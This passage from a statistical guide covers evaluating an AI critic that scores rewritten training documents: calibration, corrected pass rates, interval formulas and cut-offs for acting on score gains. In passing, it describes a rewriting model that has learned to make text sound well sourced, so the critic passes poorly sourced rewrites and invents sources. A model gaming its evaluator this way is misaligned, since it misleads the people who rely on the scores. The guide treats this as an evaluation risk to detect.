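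Lyu and Thompson then recalibrated the scores using workers' ratings, which removed almost all the error in the averages. But when they applied the threshold of 7 to the recalibrated scores, the typical judge's share of acceptable answers was still wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. A constant estimate that ignored the judge did about as well, so a correct overall share is no evidence that the judge can tell which answers are acceptable.

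The recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. A relationship this weak can narrow a confidence interval by at most about 4% under the formula for prediction-powered inference, and Lyu and Thompson found little or no gain in practice. Each answer had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variation must come from differences between workers.

### Correcting a pass rate

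A filter turns a critic's scores into pass or fail, and the pass rate needs correcting for the critic's errors. The formula from the previous section for correcting a judge's total, θ = (q − f)/(h − f), works here too. θ is the estimated share of good documents, q is the share of all documents that the critic passes, h is the share of good documents that it passes (its sensitivity), and f is the share of bad documents that it passes (1 minus its specificity). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate an interval for θ when h and f both come from a human-rated sample.

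Suppose a critic passes 50% of 10,000 documents. In an earlier project, people rated 100 good documents, of which the critic passed 90, and 100 bad ones, of which it passed 30. The corrected pass rate is:

(0.50 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.33

So only a third of the documents are really good enough. The standard error combines the uncertainty in all three rates:

SE = √[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × h(1 − h)/m₁]/(h − f)

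Here n is the number of documents the critic scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good documents that people rated. The result is 5.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 23% to 44%. For small samples, the paper adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count so that the interval isn't too narrow.

This correction doesn't require the human-rated sample to have the same share of good documents as the new set. Half of the documents in the earlier project were good, compared with a third of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference would overestimate the new share. The critic passed 60% of the earlier sample, 10 points more than the true share, and subtracting those 10 points from the new pass rate of 50% would give 40%.

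However, error rates measured on originals apply to rewrites only if the critic makes the same mistakes at the same rates on both. This is doubtful. A critic that rarely passes a badly sourced original may often pass a badly sourced rewrite, because the rewriting model has learned to make its text sound well sourced.

If the team can get 200 new human ratings of randomly chosen documents, those are more useful than the old ones. An estimate from the new ratings alone would have a standard error of 3.3 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the variance of a prediction-powered estimate for pass-or-fail labels.

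For this example, the formula in that 2026 paper gives a standard error of 3.2 points with λ fixed at 1, and choosing the best λ lowers it to 2.8.

Choi and colleagues found that few judges are accurate enough for this correction to beat rating documents directly. If a critic's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the documents are good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on people's choices between chatbot answers and found none accurate enough, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

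### The smallest change worth acting on

None of these estimates gives the team a minimum score change for using a rewrite. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) answered a similar question for machine translation. It used human ratings for 6,530 pairs of systems to find how large a difference in an automatic score must be before people agree about which system is better.

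They sorted the pairs by score difference. At each point along the scale, they took the 300 nearest pairs and calculated how often people and the metric preferred the same system. They then fitted a smooth curve:

agreement = a/(1 + exp(−b × difference))

The constant a is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and b sets how quickly agreement rises. For BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, a difference of 1.39 points corresponded to 70% agreement, and no difference, however large, reached 90%. A newer metric, CometKiwi, reached 70% at 0.33 points and 90% at 0.85.

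Statistical significance can't replace such a curve. As Kocmi and colleagues added more test sentences, the score difference between two systems stayed about the same while the p-value kept falling. With enough text, a difference too small for people to notice becomes statistically significant.

The curve also depends on what people are comparing. A gain of 2 BLEU points between versions of one system matched human judgement about 90% of the time, but the same gain between unrelated systems matched it only about 55% of the time. A team should therefore draw a new curve when it changes its critic or its rewriting method.

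With 200 checks, the sourcing team can draw only a rough curve. Suppose 40 of the 80 pairs in the middle band had rises below 1.0. People preferred the rewrite in 17 of those (43%), in 25 of the other 40 (63%), and in 26 of the 40 pairs in the top band (65%). Below 0.5, they preferred it in only 13% of pairs. People therefore seem to usually see an improvement only when the rise is about 1 point or more, but each of the three higher figures has a margin of error of about 15 points. The team should test any cut-off it picks this way on new pairs, since Hu and Tang found that scores used for selection overstate the gain.

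The right cut-off also depends on how the rewrites will be used. A rewrite that is no better than the original does little harm as ordinary training text, but in a contrastive pair it would teach the model to prefer some irrelevant difference. Even in the top band, 14 of the 40 rewrites were no better or were worse, so the team shouldn't build contrastive pairs from these score changes without further checks.

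### Deciding what to do

With its limits written down in advance, the team can choose between four actions:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| People rate the edited texts higher by at least the minimum gain, even at the low end of the interval | Accept the edits |
| The critic's changes follow people's, but are too large or too small by a similar proportion throughout | Recalibrate the scores |
| Raters agree with each other, but the critic's changes hardly follow theirs | Retrain the critic |
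| Trained raters often disagree about the same pair | Rewrite the rubric |

A flawed critic can still pick out edits that are good on average, so more than one action may be necessary. In the sourcing example, the team wanted a gain of 0.3 points. The interval for the 4,000 rewrites it plans to use starts at 0.42, so the team can accept them. But it should hold them back if raters found invented sources, whatever the average gain.

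The critic's score changes were about twice as large as people's in every band, so they need recalibrating. Halving them would give a more accurate estimate of the gain, but it wouldn't show which rewrites only sound better sourced. If the team also uses a threshold of 4 to filter documents, it needs to calibrate that threshold separately, with ratings of single documents.

If a critic's correlation with people is low, the team should check how closely two people's ratings of the same pairs agree before retraining it. If rating errors are independent, even a perfect critic's correlation with one rater can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two raters. If two raters' changes have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 0.71, so a critic at 0.6 is already doing well. If their correlation is 0.9, the limit is 0.95 and the same critic has a lot of room to improve.

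If the critic is at fault, the team can have the teacher score the same 200 pairs. Suppose the critic rewards phrases such as "according to geological records". If the teacher does too, the team needs a better prompt or a different teacher. If the teacher gets these pairs right, the critic probably needs more examples of this kind in its training data. Either way, the team has to test the new critic on pairs that weren't used to fix it.

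When raters disagree, their notes can show whether they misunderstood the rubric or the rubric doesn't settle the question, such as whether a vague reference to "records" counts as a source. Retraining the raters may fix a misunderstanding. If the rubric has a gap, it needs to be reworded, and then the teacher has to relabel the data and a new critic has to be trained, because the old critic learned from labels based on the old wording.

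If the interval includes the minimum gain, such as 0.2 to 0.5 when the minimum is 0.3, the team can't tell from the ratings whether the gain is large enough. It has to collect more ratings or decide how much risk it will accept. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many ratings.
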